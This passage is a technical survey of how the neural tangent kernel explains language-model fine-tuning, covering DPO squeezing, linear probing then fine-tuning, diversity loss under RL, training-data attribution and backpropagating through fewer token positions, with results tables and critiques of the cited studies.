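| DPO epochs | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
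|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The remedy makes the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, as the theory predicts. But the remedy also doubles the number of answers in the first stage, which may account for some of the gain. The comparison left out degenerate answers, such as endlessly repeated phrases, the failure that squeezing should make more common. Ren and Sutherland report that these were rarer with the remedy.

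Later work suggests that the downward push should be better controlled rather than removed. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in models that combine images and text, and traces it to rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. For these answers, the factor 1 − a often doesn't shrink the push enough. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tests the two halves of DPO separately. Raising the probability of preferred answers accounted for most of the effect on prompts like those in training, but lowering the probability of rejected answers helped shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts later in training.

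### Why training the output layer first helps

For a model with features φ(x) and a linear output layer, f(x) = Vφ(x) + b, the kernel is the sum of two parts:

Θ(x, x′) = (φ(x) · φ(x′) + 1) I + V J(x) J(x′)ᵀ Vᵀ,

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the weights below the output layer. The feature part comes from training V and b, and the gradient part from training everything below them. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, use this split to explain a common two-stage method: train only the output layer, then fine-tune the whole model.

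Kumar and colleagues had argued that a good output layer leaves smaller errors to correct, so fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features less. Tomihari and Sato add a second reason, the size of the output layer's weights, V. Doubling V doubles the push on the features but quadruples the gradient part of the kernel, because V appears in it twice. The lower layers can then produce the same change in the output while the features move half as far.

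Training the output layer makes V much larger, because cross-entropy keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. With RoBERTa-base on CB, a small entailment dataset, the norm of V rose from 0.95 to 24.8, whereas fine-tuning the whole model directly left it at 0.96. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled V at the start of fine-tuning, the features almost always changed less with a larger norm.

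In the kernels computed for CB, the gradient part contributed about 20% of the predicted update at the start of ordinary fine-tuning, but nearly all of it after output-layer training. Kernel regression with the whole kernel reached a test accuracy of 79.8% at the start of ordinary fine-tuning and 86.3% after output-layer training, compared with 79.2% for the feature part alone.

The kernels are measured at the start of fine-tuning, but the explanation relies on the assumption that one epoch with a fixed kernel is a fair approximation to the rest of fine-tuning. The large output layer also increases overconfidence. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64% for the two-stage method and 53% for ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the logits by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14% and 26%.

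### Reinforcement learning and loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning gives more weight to the model's own answers that earn a high reward. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses the same decomposition but replaces −G with the reward times (e_y − π), where y is a token the model has sampled. The feature part of the kernel multiplies this term by the inner product of the features at the two inputs.

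Tomihari proved that if these inner products are never negative, the feature part of a positively rewarded update favours the sampled token most at every input, whatever the text there. The features of different samples did turn out to be similar:

| Model | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.606 | 0.085 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.656 | 0.324 | 0.042 |

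Tomihari argues that because the model samples its likely tokens most often, these updates reinforce its existing preferences, which raises its confidence and reduces diversity. The argument is incomplete. If every token in the three-token example earned a reward of 1, the average update would be zero, because "yes" would gain whenever the model sampled it but lose just as much, on average, when the model sampled the others. Confidence rises systematically only if rewards differ between answers or a finite sample happens to be unbalanced. The change can then spread to other prompts with similar features.

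The experiments do show the loss of diversity. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, a method that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. The entropy of the first token's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, fell throughout training, and the answers became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's advantage over the original shrank when each was scored on the best of many answers. Part of the gain in reward therefore seems to come from choosing good answers more often rather than finding new ones.

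Tomihari measured the features, which gives direct evidence about the feature part of the kernel. The evidence about the gradient part is less direct. It comes from the output layer V, which appears in the gradient part and finished changing sooner than the other layers. Tomihari takes this as a sign that useful learning depends on adapting V early, and proposes training only the output layer with reinforcement learning before training the whole model.

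On Pythia-2.8B, over three runs, the output-layer stage alone hardly raised the reward, but the reward then rose faster than usual during full training, especially in the first epoch. However, the method adds a stage of training, so the comparison doesn't hold total training constant. The method addresses slow learning but doesn't restore diversity. Its benefit has a different cause from the one Tomihari and Sato found for supervised fine-tuning, because V didn't grow and the features changed as much as before. The largest changes in V were for tokens related to document structure, such as "Appendix" and the end-of-text marker.

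The squeezing effect may contribute to the same loss. *SPS* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning moves probability to tokens that already dominate, so the model explores fewer lines of reasoning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the decomposition to GRPO and uses influence scores to find tokens in wrong answers that training shouldn't penalise. Not penalising them raised the average scores of several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics benchmarks.

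### Tracing predictions back to training data

The same formula can estimate which training examples caused a prediction. One small step on x′ changes the loss at x by approximately

−η G(x)ᵀ Θ(x, x′) G(x′),

which is −η times the inner product of the two loss gradients. TracIn, a method that Ren and Sutherland cite as an application of learning dynamics, adds up such products over copies of the model saved during training. It computes gradients at each saved point, so it measures a changing kernel, though only at those points. NTK-Selector's scores, by contrast, come from the kernel before fine-tuning.

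TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the after-kernel. It linearises a trained model around its final weights, compresses the gradients with a random projection and averages the results over several trained models. The kernel is therefore approximate and computed only at the final weights. TRAK also relies on the assumption that removing training examples would change the linearised model's outputs in the same way as retraining the real model without those examples.

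Gradient similarity alone can mislead when the training data contains duplicates. If a prediction depends on a pair of identical examples, removing one may hardly change it, because the other remains. Shapley values deal with this by averaging an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could be added to the training set, so duplicates share the credit equally. An exact calculation for n examples requires training on each of 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a million runs for only 20 examples. FreeShap, a method from 2024, samples the orders and replaces each fine-tuning run with kernel regression, using the pretrained model's empirical NTK. It assumes that this kernel stays fixed, so the errors of the kernel description of fine-tuning carry over to its scores.

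### Which token positions to train through

Fine-tuning normally sends gradients back through every position in a text, which takes a lot of memory. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) use the kernel to choose a smaller set of positions. They assume the kernel regime and give each position t its own Gram matrix K_t, built from the gradients of the output at that position.

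In a model that reads from left to right, later positions have access to more of the text. Kowsher and Chen prove that if a single linear map that never lengthens a vector can recover the hidden state at position t from the one at t + 1, then the kernel at t + 1, K_{t+1}, is at least as large as K_t in every direction, up to a small error. Training through the last position alone could then fit any labels that training through all positions could. The theorem uses hidden states in place of gradients, so it covers only the feature part of the kernel.

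Their check of the linear map is less convincing than it looks. They fitted the map to 512 texts on Llama-3-8B and found errors of about 10⁻¹³, but the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear map can almost always fit that few texts exactly, whatever the relationship between the positions. They checked the limit on the map's size with a different map, in a smaller model. As more direct evidence, they report that the predicted ordering of the Gram matrices held at every position they tested on Llama-3-8B.

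Kowsher and Chen also describe each position as a narrow bottleneck, because the sum of K_t's eigenvalues is only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one. That ratio mostly shows that one eigenvalue dominates, but with 500 examples on RoBERTa-base, reaching 95% of the sum took between 215 and 340 eigenvalues.

The practical rule, to train only through the last positions, worked well with enough of them. These are average accuracies for full fine-tuning:

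| Positions trained | Commonsense questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.4% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 100 | 83.4% | 79.0% |
| 300 | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| All | 83.1% | 82.9% |

With 300 positions, the mathematics runs used 88 GB of GPU memory instead of 95 GB. The theory correctly predicts that late positions work better, but its minimum of one position is a poor guide to how many to use. Kowsher and Chen attribute the difference to slow optimisation and describe the kernel as a design tool, not an exact account of fine-tuning.

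They also tested whether the kernel stays stable when Llama-3-8B trains through 100 positions, by comparing the Gram matrices of hidden states before and after fine-tuning at four layers and five positions. The cosine similarity was 0.95 to 0.99 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.92 to 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On ARC-Challenge, nearly all the change came in the first of four epochs.

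The median similarity on ARC-Challenge was 0.94. Even after the best possible rescaling, this leaves a difference of 34% of the matrix's norm. The weights moved by only about 1% of their size, but even a small movement can change the gradients. Kowsher and Chen compared hidden states, so their test doesn't show whether the gradient part of the kernel also stayed stable.
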